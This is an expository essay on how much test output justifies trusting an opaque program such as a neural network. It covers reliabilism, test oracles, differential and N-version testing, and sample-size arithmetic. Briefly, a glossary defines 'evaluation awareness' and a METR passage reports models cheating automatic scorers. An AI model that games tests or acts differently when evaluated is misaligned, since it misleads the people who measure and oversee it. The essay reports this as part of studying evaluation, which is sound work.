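# How much observed output is enough to trust an algorithm nobody understands

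## The problem: a program you can run but not explain

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. For most programs testing is a secondary check, because somebody wrote the code to a plan and can say why it works. With an *opaque algorithm*, anyone can read the code and run it, but nobody can explain how it reaches its outputs. Scientists, doctors and companies still rely on such programs, largely because the outputs have been right so far. How much correct output is enough to justify this reliance, and what a user may then take for granted, is partly a matter of statistics and partly an unsettled question in the philosophy of knowledge.

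Suppose someone receives a program of 2,000 bits, about as much data as 250 typed characters. It takes a 64-bit number (a whole number below 2^64, roughly 18 quintillion) and returns "prime" or "composite". A note says that it is always right. It is also guaranteed to stop within a million steps, or about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. The code is a string of shifts, multiplications and comparisons with unexplained constants, and nobody who has read it can say what it has to do with divisibility. The recipient can run it as often as they like, and the question is how much output they should see before they believe the note.

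Students of programming meet an easier version of this problem. In *An Example*, a lecture slide from the University of Minnesota Duluth, the lecturer shows a one-line procedure, claims that it squares its argument and asks whether the class should believe it. A reader can answer by reasoning about the code. Starting from 0, the procedure adds 2n − 1 to its own result for n − 1, so it sums the first n odd numbers, which always add up to n². This proves the claim for every whole number from 0 up without any tests. Reasoning also shows that the procedure never stops when given −1, because it counts down away from zero. No test on positive numbers would reveal this. The recipient of the primality program has no such argument, only test runs and whatever they can learn from the code without understanding it.

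A trained neural network fits the same description. It consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe of arithmetic that combines them with the input. The recipe has a known length, so the computation for each output has a known maximum (a language model, which writes text piece by piece, also needs a cap on the number of pieces). The weights can be read, but reading them does not help much. Scientific American observed of AlphaGo, Google's go-playing network, that even a programmer who inspected every parameter would learn little, because whatever drives a decision is spread across billions of connections. The main difference from the primality program is size. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each is 1.6 trillion bits long.

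### Opacity and the other terms

Philosophers call this condition *epistemic opacity*. In 2009, Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on knowledge. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, define opacity in terms of justification: a process is opaque to people who cannot access and check every step that justifies the result. A "hello world" program in machine code is transparent to someone who knows the processor's circuits. Most scientific computing is *essentially* opaque, because no human has the time and memory to survey the steps. The primality program may be opaque only for now, since a number theorist might recognise the method next year.

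In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo count an algorithm as opaque if a person lacks justification for its input, its procedure or its output. The user of a face-recognition network may not know which photographs it was trained on or what its inner layers compute, and she may see it report that two photographs show different people when she knows they show the same person. The primality program's input is a plain number, but its procedure is unknown, and testing has to determine whether its outputs are justified.

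The rest of the vocabulary comes mostly from testing and statistics.

| Term | Meaning | In the primality example |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime bound | a guaranteed upper limit on the number of steps the program takes on an input of a given size | a million steps |
| Program length (ℓ) | the size of the program in bits | 2,000 |
| Specification | the statement of which output is correct for each input | "prime" exactly when the number is above 1 and has no divisors but 1 and itself |
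| Test oracle | whatever delivers the verdict "right" or "wrong" on an output | a slower primality program with a proof behind it |
| Failure | an output that violates the specification | "prime" for 91, which is 7 × 13 |
| Bug | a defect in the program that causes failures on some inputs | a wrong constant that lets certain products through |
| Operational distribution | how often each input occurs in the use for which the program is to be trusted | every 64-bit number equally often |
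| Failure probability (p) | the chance that the program fails on one input drawn from the operational distribution | the share of 64-bit numbers it gets wrong |
| Confidence level (1 − δ) | one minus the chance δ that the test procedure accepts a program whose p exceeds a stated limit ε | ε of one in a million, δ of 5% |
| Fresh test | a test that played no part in writing, training or choosing the program | a number drawn at random after the code is final |
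| Checker | a simple, trusted procedure that verifies a single output without trusting the program behind it | a multiplication routine |
| Certificate | extra output that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly | two factors of a composite number |
| Evaluation awareness | an AI model's ability to tell that a test is under way, which may change what it does | does not arise if the output depends on the number alone |

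A 95% confidence level means that a program worse than ε would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a program that passes has a 95% chance of being good. That chance also depends on how likely the program was to be good before testing.

### Three claims that go by the name of trust

Someone who says "I trust this program" may mean any of three things, and the evidence they need differs a great deal.

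Claim A is that the program is right on every input. For the primality program, this covers all 18 quintillion numbers, and one counterexample would disprove the claim. The only ways to establish it are to prove it from the code or to run the program on every input and check each output against a trustworthy oracle. At a millisecond per run, one machine would need about 585 million years to test every input.

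Claim B is that the program's failure rate on inputs of a stated kind is at most some bound (p ≤ ε), such as one in a million for numbers drawn evenly from the 64-bit range. Fresh tests drawn at random from the operational distribution can support this, to a confidence level that depends on the number of tests. B may well be true of a program with known bugs. But the failure rate depends on the kind of input. Only about one in 43 of the numbers below 2^64 is prime, so a program that always returns "composite" is right nearly 98% of the time on numbers drawn evenly from that range. In a use where half the numbers are prime, it fails half the time.

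Claim C is that the program stays right when conditions change. The mix of inputs may shift, somebody may start searching for numbers on which it fails, a different compiler may translate the code, or the user may want to go beyond 64 bits. Tests under the old conditions alone are not enough to establish this claim. We also need tests under the new conditions, a checker on every answer, or an explanation of why the program works that does not depend on what changed. A proof of A would cover a new mix of inputs and a deliberate search for failures, since the program would be right on every input, but it would not cover a change of compiler.

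Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that programmers work with a mental model of their machine and mostly do not plan for failures in the hardware, the operating system or the compiler. Everyone knows these simplifying assumptions are false. Paulson contrasts this with the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark that, with any empirical law, "one does not know its limitations". The good record of an opaque program looks more like Wigner's case, because it is a regularity that has held so far but whose limits nobody can identify.

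### What the code and the time limit provide

Having a program's code is useful even to someone who doesn't understand it. They can choose the inputs, including awkward ones, and repeat any run. They can copy the program to test it on many machines at once, then deploy a copy identical to the one that passed. They can also measure the program's length, which matters because a short program has less room to store memorised answers.

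The most useful thing they can find out is whether the program has access to a clock, a network connection, stored state or a source of randomness. They don't need to understand the algorithm to do this, since they can run the code inside an interpreter that provides none of these things. A program that reads the clock could be right until a certain date and wrong afterwards. If a program has none of the four and the machine works properly, its output depends only on the input, so a number checked once doesn't need to be checked again. (For a language model that picks its words at random, the random seed has to count as part of the input.) Learning anything deeper from the code is hard.

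The runtime bound guarantees an answer, but not that the answer is right. Without the bound, a tester who has waited an hour cannot tell a slow program from one that will never finish, as with the squaring procedure on −1. The bound also lets the tester estimate in advance how long testing will take. At a millisecond each, a million tests take about 17 minutes, plus any time the oracle needs.

Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist, said that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His reason was that there are too many inputs to try them all. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) gives a different reason, which would hold even if infinitely many tests were possible. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot rule out that the system can also do something not yet observed. A program that has returned "prime" for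 7 a thousand times may return "composite" on the next run. Tests can, however, establish that a behaviour exists. If a toy fortune-telling ball is required to be able to produce "ask again later", seeing it do so once is enough to show that it meets the requirement.

Torabi Dashti and Basin also point out that analysing source code can demonstrate that a behaviour is absent, and that a tester who knows independently of the tests that the system is deterministic can conclude much more from each observation. The recipient of the primality program knows this, so only Dijkstra's original reason remains, and for a program with finitely many inputs that is a matter of time and computing power. Establishing claim A by testing would still take 585 million years or a very large number of machines. Claim B avoids this problem because it allows for remaining bugs and limits only how often they do harm.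 Claim C is harder to establish than A because the inputs that matter may lie outside anything the tester thought to sample.

### Whether a track record can justify belief

B is a claim about frequency, and some philosophers think frequent enough success is all that justified belief requires. Alvin Goldman's reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes the next good cup more probable, whereas a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computers and call it *computational reliabilism*. Researchers may believe the results of a simulation they cannot survey, provided it yields trustworthy results most of the time. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people in general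 already take this attitude to machine learning without saying so.

The theory requires more than a good track record. Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability: verification and validation, agreement among differently built models, a track record of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. They don't say how to weigh them. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that reliability is a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, which a track record can only indicate. He wants technical performance, scientific theory built into the algorithm, and scrutiny by a community.

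Durán's cautionary example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to sort some 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on random labels, the figure fell to 48%, which suggests that overfitting does not explain the first result. Durán still argues that nobody is justified in believing its verdicts, because no concept of criminality went into it. The case can also be read as a failure of specification, because the labels recorded who was wanted or convicted, and Wu and Zhang took them to mark a kind of face. This objection does not apply to the 2,000-bit program, because the label "prime" records exactly the property in question. But that program also has no theory behind it and no community around it, so by Durán's own standard its recipient has only one of the three kinds of support.

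Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, supports testing from the opposite premise, that no system is wholly inscrutable, since its makers chose it for a purpose and can say why they judged it fit. He thinks careful validation does more for understanding than mechanistic explanation. This is persuasive for a bank's credit model, but it helps less with a finished program whose makers can't be questioned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, is at the other extreme. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating the quantity E[C(M(x))] far more accurately than random samples allow. If M is the model, x an input from the operational distribution and C a function that returns 1 for a failure, this quantity is p. ARC hopes to estimate it from the model's structure, and according to one description of its programme, it never trusts the input-output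 behaviour of a model, or even of its components.

The critics' strongest point is that somebody has to establish the reliability first. Durán and Formanek accept this. A segregation simulation is worthless if its random-number generator is faulty, so trust needs a chain of reliable processes, and they admit they cannot say where the chain ends. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, asks how warrant passes from the things that confer reliability to the output, and whether reliability can be established without facts about the artefact's internal workings. The chain is short for the primality program, whose oracle can be trial division, a method a schoolchild can follow, but it seems to have no obvious end for a neural network whose oracle is a panel of human judges.

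Reliability may also hold only where somebody measured it. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, notes that an AI system is typically reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable over all possible inputs, so we can't say whether it is reliable until someone specifies the range. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had some success in the United States, though how much is disputed. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best diagnoses. The more reliable of two agents can also change with the level of comparison, which is why *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) finds computational reliabilism insufficient for deciding between a doctor and a system that disagree. Claim B meets this objection by specifying its operational distribution, but Claim C does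 not. A later restatement of the theory, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), offers only "defeasible reasons" to act on outputs, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn.

The Ariane 5 rocket shows how suddenly that can happen. Its engineers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, the software tried to fit a 64-bit value for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The value was too large, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Humphreys uses the term "statistically insignificant but serious errors" for grave failures too rare to affect the success rate, and argues that one of them can be enough to withdraw trust. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such an error may be bad luck, and that the algorithm itself is suspect only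 if the same error recurs when it is run again under similar conditions. That reply doesn't help a deterministic program, because its failures always recur on the same input. Humphreys' worry about serious errors does have a practical answer within claim B, at least for errors the user can describe beforehand. The user can write the disastrous kind into the specification as a separate failure, with its own much smaller ε, and run the extra tests this requires.

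## Deciding what counts as a correct output

To estimate a failure probability, a tester runs the program many times and counts the failures. The count depends on the test oracle, the person or mechanism that judges whether each output is correct. If those judgments are bad, running more tests makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate, so the choice of oracle comes before the number of tests.

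The recipient of the primality program can check its outputs by trial division. A composite 64-bit number has a factor below 2^32, about 4.3 billion, so it is enough to try 2 and the odd numbers up to that point. At a billion divisions per second, confirming a large prime takes about two seconds, compared with a millisecond for the program itself. Most composites have a small factor and take far less time, so checking a million random numbers takes under a day. Trial division is useless as an oracle for 200-digit numbers because it would take far too long.

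The classic account of this difficulty is *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker. She calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if finding the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Some such programs were written to find an answer that nobody knew. Others produce more output than anyone could check. She also includes programs whose tester has misunderstood what they should do, since the tester then judges them against a different specification from the author's. Testers can still reject absurd outputs without knowing the right ones. They can also try simple inputs with known answers, although a program that handles those may fail on the hard inputs that people need it for.

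Testers who lack an oracle, a reliable way to tell whether an output is correct, need a substitute, and the substitutes are fallible. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes two mistakes a tester can make when relying on a fallible oracle. A miss is believing that the program passed when it did something wrong, and a false alarm is believing that it failed when it behaved properly.

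### Comparing two programs

A tester who has no known correct output to compare against can run another program for the same job on the same input and investigate any difference. Weyuker called the second program a pseudo-oracle. The method is usually called *differential testing*. Cuoq's *Csmith testing* (2012) takes its description of the standard form from a 1998 account by William McKeeman.

Testers can find bugs in C compilers, which translate programs written in C into machine instructions, without working out the correct output themselves. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables. A script translates the program with several compilers, runs the translations and compares the checksums. If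 two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong, and with three or more the minority is probably wrong.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, turned a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returns true. Even CompCert, which has a mathematical proof of correctness, produced wrong code because of bugs in parts the proof did not cover.

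A disagreement between two programs is therefore good evidence of a bug, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right. In *The problem with differential testing*, Cuoq (2013) uses cases where a number gets rounded twice to look for C programs that all the compilers get wrong in the same way. He also recalls a vote among six compilers that split 3–3. *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?* says that the same bug "almost never" turns up in several compilers. This is encouraging, but if every compiler in the comparison has the same bug, their outputs agree and the bug goes uncounted.

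The comparison itself can also go wrong. *How to waste a Friday evening* (Cuoq, 2011) describes a case in which GCC mistranslated a program in 32-bit mode and happened to give the same result as a correct 64-bit translation. Cuoq double-checked with a second compiler but forgot to switch it to 32-bit mode. Both compilers therefore contradicted his analysis tool, which was right, and he spent the evening looking for a bug that wasn't there. The random test programs can also be faulty. *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?* reports that the Csmith team found at least ten compiler bugs for each bug in Csmith.

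Checking the primality program against a second program can miss errors if both rely on the same idea. One well-known shortcut is to divide 2^(n−1) by n and check whether the remainder is 1, as it is for every odd prime. The remainder is also 1 for 341, which is 11 × 31, so two programs that rely on this shortcut will agree that 341 is prime, however different their code looks. Since the recipient can't tell which shortcut the 2,000 bits contain, if any, the safest comparison is with a method that uses none, such as trial division.

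### Checking outputs against each other

A tester with no second program for comparison can sometimes check relations that must hold between the first program's outputs. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced this approach in 1998 as *metamorphic testing*. For example, if a program computes sines, its answers for x and π − x should be equal apart from rounding, and the tester can check this without knowing the sine of either number. Csmith's users can similarly test a single compiler by compiling the same program under different optimisation settings and comparing the checksums.

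The primality program has to satisfy a relation of this kind. Take any n above 3 and run the program on n, n + 2 and n + 4. One of these numbers is always a multiple of 3:

- if n leaves no remainder when divided by 3, it is n;
- if n leaves remainder 1, it is n + 2;
- if n leaves remainder 2, it is n + 4.

Among any three consecutive odd numbers above 3, one is a multiple of 3 and therefore composite, so a program that tests for primes should never answer "prime" for all three. If it does, the tester has found a failure without knowing any of the right answers in advance.

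The relation is much weaker than it looks, though, because the program can only violate it by calling a multiple of 3 prime. If it wrongly calls 91 prime, the triples containing 91 are 87, 89, 91; 89, 91, 93; and 91, 93, 95. Each includes 87 or 93, so the error goes undetected as long as the program gets those right. Even a million such triples test only the multiples of 3. A program that always answers "composite" also passes them all. A second relation catches that program. There is always a prime strictly between n and 2n for any n above 1, so the program must be wrong if it calls every number from 101 to 199 composite.

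Constructing inputs with known answers is more productive. The product of any two whole numbers above 1 is composite, so the tester can multiply two large numbers and check that the program classifies the result as composite. This provides an unlimited supply of hard composites with very little computation, but it can't reveal a prime that the program misclassifies as composite. Metamorphic testing always has this limitation, because each relation can rule out only certain errors. The tester has to work out which ones, since passing the test provides no evidence about the rest.

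### Many versions and a vote

With several independently written programs, a tester can take the majority answer as the right one. Engineers proposed this in the 1970s as a way to build reliable systems and called it *N-version programming*. Its appeal is that two versions should rarely fail on the same input. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are statistically independent, meaning that one version's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, then the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or three in a million. Some advocates concluded that testers could also run two versions on huge numbers of inputs without checking the outputs, as long as the versions agreed.

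*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system, which uses radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Their oracle was a twenty-eighth program, which had already been through several million tests, and they recorded a failure if any of a version's 241 results for an input differed from the oracle's.

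The versions were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them too. A tester who used version 20 as the oracle for version 8 could have missed all 323 failures if both versions gave the same wrong answers.

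Different students sometimes made the same mistake. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is sound in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. This mistake made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times, so versions that share a mistake need not fail together. Knight and Leveson later found that apparently unrelated mistakes can also make versions fail together, if they affect the same difficult inputs.

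Taking a vote among three versions still made failures roughly 17 times rarer. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed on about one input in a million, making failures about 600 times rarer.

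Knight and Leveson were replying to years of attacks on the experiment by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. The critics objected that the student programmers had worked without a rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to a UCLA study in which two versions had an identical fault only once among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had not tested independence and that it counted faults in the code, while a vote depends on whether versions fail on the same inputs. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

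Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a replication. A NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran 20 versions from a different project on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. This seems decisive against that assumption as a general rule, but not against N-version programming. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that their result held for the problem they studied and that nobody should calculate reliability as if failures were independent. How strongly failures correlate in other projects remained open, and Lyu, another of the critics, still called the matter "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005).

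Cost used to limit N-version programming, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions again. But students 3,000 miles apart made the same mistakes, and there's no obvious reason to expect fewer shared mistakes from 27 programs written by one model, which learned from one body of code. A tester who wants to use such programs as an oracle should measure how often they fail together on inputs with known answers.

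### Nine packages and one seabed

The geophysicist Les Hatton and his collaborator Andy Roberts compared programs that professionals had written for a problem where nobody knew the correct output. Oil companies look for deposits by sending sound into the seabed and processing the echoes into a picture of the rock layers. Competing firms had written their own software for this in secret, often from the same published mathematics. Hatton and Roberts gave nine commercial packages the same data, specified every adjustable setting in a 46-page document, and compared the intermediate results after each of 14 standard processing steps.

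Hatton (1997) reports in *The T-Experiments* that, apart from two subtle errors, the packages agreed to within 0.001% after the first step, which only reads in the data. By the last step, where a geologist starts to interpret the picture, they differed by around 100%. Agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one, and some of the geologists' conclusions depended on two or three. Hatton warns that a company could drill a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place. According to the abstract of the original 1994 study, which Wilson (2021) reproduces in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

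Differences between computers seem unlikely to explain the disagreement, because an earlier experiment had run one package on different machines with different compilers, and the results still agreed to four significant figures. Hatton and Roberts also traced several discrepancies to the code, and each time the developers found a fault whose correction made the discrepancy disappear. This is strong evidence that bugs caused much of the disagreement, although not every discrepancy was traced.

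A majority vote would not have solved the geologists' problem. The results fell into distinct clusters with outliers, and different packages were furthest out at different steps, so nobody could simply discard one bad package. The errors also tended to follow the underlying data instead of scattering at random, so averaging would not reliably remove them. Hatton still recommends checking any computed result with at least one independent program. That's sensible advice for finding bugs, but when the programs disagree this badly, comparing them doesn't show which answer to believe.

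### When people disagree about what is right

The packages also ran 20 proprietary steps, in which each company solved the same physical problem in its own way. Disagreement on these steps was two to seven times worse. Some of that excess probably comes from bugs, but some comes from companies answering slightly different questions. In such cases, somebody must decide which question to answer before a better oracle can help.

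Wilson reviews two later studies that show how far this can go. One compared five programs that process sonar echoes from the sea floor. Their results often differed by more than 5 decibels, roughly a factor of three in power, partly because the programs' makers had made different scientific assumptions. The other study gave independent analysts the same dataset and two hypotheses about whether a scientist's gender and professional status affect how much they talk in meetings. The analysts could define "status" by job title, by the ranking of the person's institution or by citations. Some of the 29 analyses in the final sample found statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Each analysis may have correctly answered its own version of the question.

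A specification can also leave some inputs without a single right answer. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which it may choose among several options. A program that contains any of these can give different results under two correct compilers, so most of the work in Csmith goes into avoiding them. Even the definition of "prime" required a decision about the number 1, which some mathematicians counted as a prime until the early twentieth century.

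Some requirements cannot be checked one output at a time. Torabi Dashti and Basin discuss a simplified privacy rule that says every input must share its output with some other input, so that nobody can work out the input from the output alone. No single output can break this rule, and a tester who has not found the second input may simply not have tried it yet. Because a failure probability per input is meaningless for such a rule, the tester has to state and test the rule separately.

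For much of what people ask of language models, the oracle is a human judge, and qualified judges differ. Suppose two doctors answering yes or no agree on 90% of cases. On the other 10%, a program can agree with only one of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 95%. Comparing the program with these doctors therefore can't show that it fails less than 5% of the time, even if it is always right. Users can also differ about what they want. A lawyer may want a literal translation of a letter while its recipient wants a fluent one, in which case an output that is correct for one is a failure for the other. Each specification therefore has its own p.

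### Faulty answers in tests of AI models

AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, have the same problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and automated tests check whether a model's solution is correct. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks in this benchmark that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or about one in six of the whole benchmark.

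Expert-written answers can also be wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Earlier scores therefore reflected errors in the benchmark as well as errors by the models.

The evaluation organisation METR ran into a disagreement about the specification itself when it had to decide how to score cheating. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating is scored. A model cheats when it gets its output past the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended. Such a run can be counted as a failure, counted as a success or left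 out. Counting it as a failure makes sense for someone who wants to delegate the work, while someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating may prefer to leave it out. METR does not consider the figures robust, but the more than twentyfold range comes from the choice of scoring rule rather than a shortage of tests.

### The arithmetic of a faulty oracle

For yes/no answers, it is easy to calculate the damage that a faulty oracle does. Let p be the program's failure probability and η (eta) the probability that the oracle is wrong, and suppose that their errors are independent. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The program alone is wrong with probability p(1 − η), and the oracle alone with probability η(1 − p). The tester therefore sees a disagreement rate of

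q = p(1 − η) + η(1 − p) = p + η − 2pη.

The last term appears because two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer, so the tester records agreement.

| Oracle error η | Disagreement if p = 0 | If p = 0.1% | If p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1998% | 1.098% |
| 2% | 2% | 2.096% | 2.96% |
| 10% | 10% | 10.08% | 10.8% |

With an oracle that is wrong 2% of the time, a perfect program appears to fail on one input in 50. Suppose the user requires p to be at most one in 1,000. A program exactly at this limit would show 2.096% disagreement, which the tester would have to distinguish from 2%. In principle, the tester can solve the formula for p, which gives p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η), but this requires knowing η very precisely. If the tester believes that η is 1.9% when it is really 2%, a perfect program appears to have a failure probability of 0.104%, which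 is over the limit. In practice, nobody can confirm a limit of one in 1,000 with this oracle unless someone more reliable settles the disagreements.

Shared errors are a worse problem because they hide the program's failures. Let c be the probability that the program and the oracle are both wrong on the same input. For yes/no answers, q = p + η − 2c, with c = pη if the errors are independent. If the program and the oracle fail on exactly the same 2% of inputs, then p, η and c are all 2% and q is zero. The tester sees perfect agreement even though the program is wrong one time in 50. More runs don't help, because every shared error counts as a pass. Knight and Leveson's versions 8 and 20 show that such overlap can arise even between programs written by people who never met.

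### Rules, disputes and reporting

Testers can avoid much of this trouble by writing down how they will judge outputs before they see any. They need to decide how much rounding error to allow, what to do with inputs that the specification doesn't cover and whether a crash counts as a failure. The question of crashes came up in the dispute over N-version programming. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors at once, so a vote without a majority would not count as one. Knight and Leveson replied that, by this rule, a program that always aborts is perfectly reliable. They are surely right about a missile interceptor, but stopping may be the correct behaviour for a railway signal that turns red whenever two programs disagree. Either rule can be reasonable, but a tester who chooses after seeing the results can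 pick the one that makes the program look better.

The next remedy is to send every disagreement to a slower and better judge, preferably one who doesn't know which answer came from the program. Suppose a program and its oracle disagree on 200 of 10,000 inputs, and the judge finds that the oracle was wrong in 197 cases and the program in three. The visible failure rate falls from 2% to 0.03%, and the judge has to review only 200 cases carefully instead of 10,000. The primality example doesn't require an expert, since two factors of a disputed number prove it is composite.

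Judging only the cases where the program and the oracle disagree leaves shared errors undetected, so the judge should also examine a random sample of the cases where they agree. Ruling out shared errors at a rate of one in 1,000 takes a sample about as large as a complete test with a perfect oracle would need. The tester can skip this sample only if there is some other reason to think that the program and the oracle make different mistakes, for example because they use different methods.

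Competent judges sometimes disagree about whether an output is correct because they read the specification differently. A single failure rate would hide this disagreement, so it is better to report the rate under each reasonable reading. If 1,000 outputs contain two clear failures and 12 disputed ones, the observed failure rate is between 0.2% and 1.4%. A user who can tolerate 3% may not need to settle the dispute, but one who needs at most 0.5% has to decide what they want the program to do before more tests can help.

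## How many correct outputs support a given failure rate

Suppose a program fails on one input in 1,000, and the tester draws inputs at random from the operational distribution and has a reliable oracle to check the outputs. The probability that the first n outputs are all correct is 0.999^n. For 100 tests this is about 90%, so 100 correct outputs are hardly evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. For 2,995 tests the probability is just under 5%.

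### Tests without a single failure

In general, a program with failure probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely the program is to pass. A tester who wants at most a chance δ of accepting a program with p above ε therefore needs enough tests that

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε). For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly ε, so n is about ln(1/δ)/ε.

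| Limit on the failure probability (ε) | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Running time for 99%, at a millisecond per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | half a second |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 46 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 77 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 53 days |

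Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while making the limit ten times lower takes ten times as many. The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs, so a clean run of 2,995 tests supports the same limit for a program that handles 64-bit numbers as for one that handles 200-digit numbers. Similarly, a pollster needs about the same sample for a city as for a country. Program length doesn't matter either, unless somebody picked the program because it passed.

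At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can claim that p is at most 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. A perfect score on a benchmark of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would support a limit of 0.6% on p, but only for tasks drawn in the same way as those 500.

*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) builds this calculation into a tool for testing programs that make random choices. The programmer specifies how often the program may break a rule and what chance of missing a violation is acceptable, and the tool calculates how many times to run the test. A limit of 1 in 100 with a 2% chance of a miss requires 390 runs, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 with a 0.1% chance requires just under 7,000. Every run uses the same input, so the result applies only to that input.

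The formula depends on conditions that are often hard to meet. EDF Energy (2024), which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, lists them in slides on testing safety devices. The tester must generate inputs at random from a model of how the device will be used, no result may depend on earlier ones, and the oracle must catch every failure. The tests must also be fresh. Unusually, the recipient of the primality program can meet all of these conditions for numbers drawn evenly from the 64-bit range.

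### Allowing a failure, and stopping early

A plan that rejects a program at its first failure will often reject good ones. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the program really fails on 1 input in 10,000, ten times better than required. It still has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,603 tests. The tester can reduce this risk by allowing one failure in a longer run. A program with failure probability ε has at most one failure in n tests with probability

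(1 − ε)^n + nε(1 − ε)^(n−1).

Setting this to 1% with ε = 0.001 requires about 6,640 tests. The protection against bad programs stays the same, but the chance of rejecting the good program falls to about 14%.

The tester has to choose one of these plans before starting. Suppose they want 95% confidence and plan to run 2,995 tests, but one fails. They extend the run to about 4,740, the right number if they had planned to allow one failure. If a second test fails, they extend it again to about 6,290, the right number for two. A tester who followed any one of these plans alone would accept a program with p = 0.001 only 5% of the time. A tester who uses all three in turn accepts it about 9% of the time, and one who keeps extending the run this way will eventually accept it.

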